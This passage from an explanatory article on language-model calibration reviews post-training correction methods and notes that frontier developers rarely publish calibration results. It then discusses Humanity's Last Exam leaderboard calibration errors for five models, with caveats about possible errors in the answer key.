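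Other methods use more than one number. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence, without changing the parameters of either. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* adjusts the model and its calibration together, with one objective to reduce overconfidence and another to preserve task performance. The second model in Damani and colleagues' experiment is also a correction after training. It nearly matched the calibration reward on HotpotQA, but users have to run two large models.

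### Frontier models in 2026

Developers of leading models rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For all nine, the reports gave results from dozens of capability and safety tests but none for calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call the review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. These models therefore have no equivalent of the GPT-4 comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much post-training changed their token probabilities.

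Some independent results exist for stated confidence. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions on dozens of academic subjects. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for it, uses the confidence that models state with their answers to calculate a root-mean-square calibration error. This squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. The encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives figures from the leaderboard for February 2026. The last column below shows roughly what each model would have scored by claiming to be certain of every answer:

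| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

All five models were badly miscalibrated, and with accuracy so low, most of the error must have been overconfidence. The more accurate models generally had lower calibration errors, partly because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident. Gemini was the most accurate, but its calibration error was only slightly lower than it would have been if its confidence had always been 100%. Claude and GPT-5 Pro were about 20 percentage points below that level. Any of these models could have brought its calibration error close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question,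 so their confidence evidently didn't reflect how hard the questions were.

These results don't show that the models are equally overconfident on ordinary questions, or that their answer probabilities are as badly calibrated as their stated confidence. Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from errors in the answer key. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated this.
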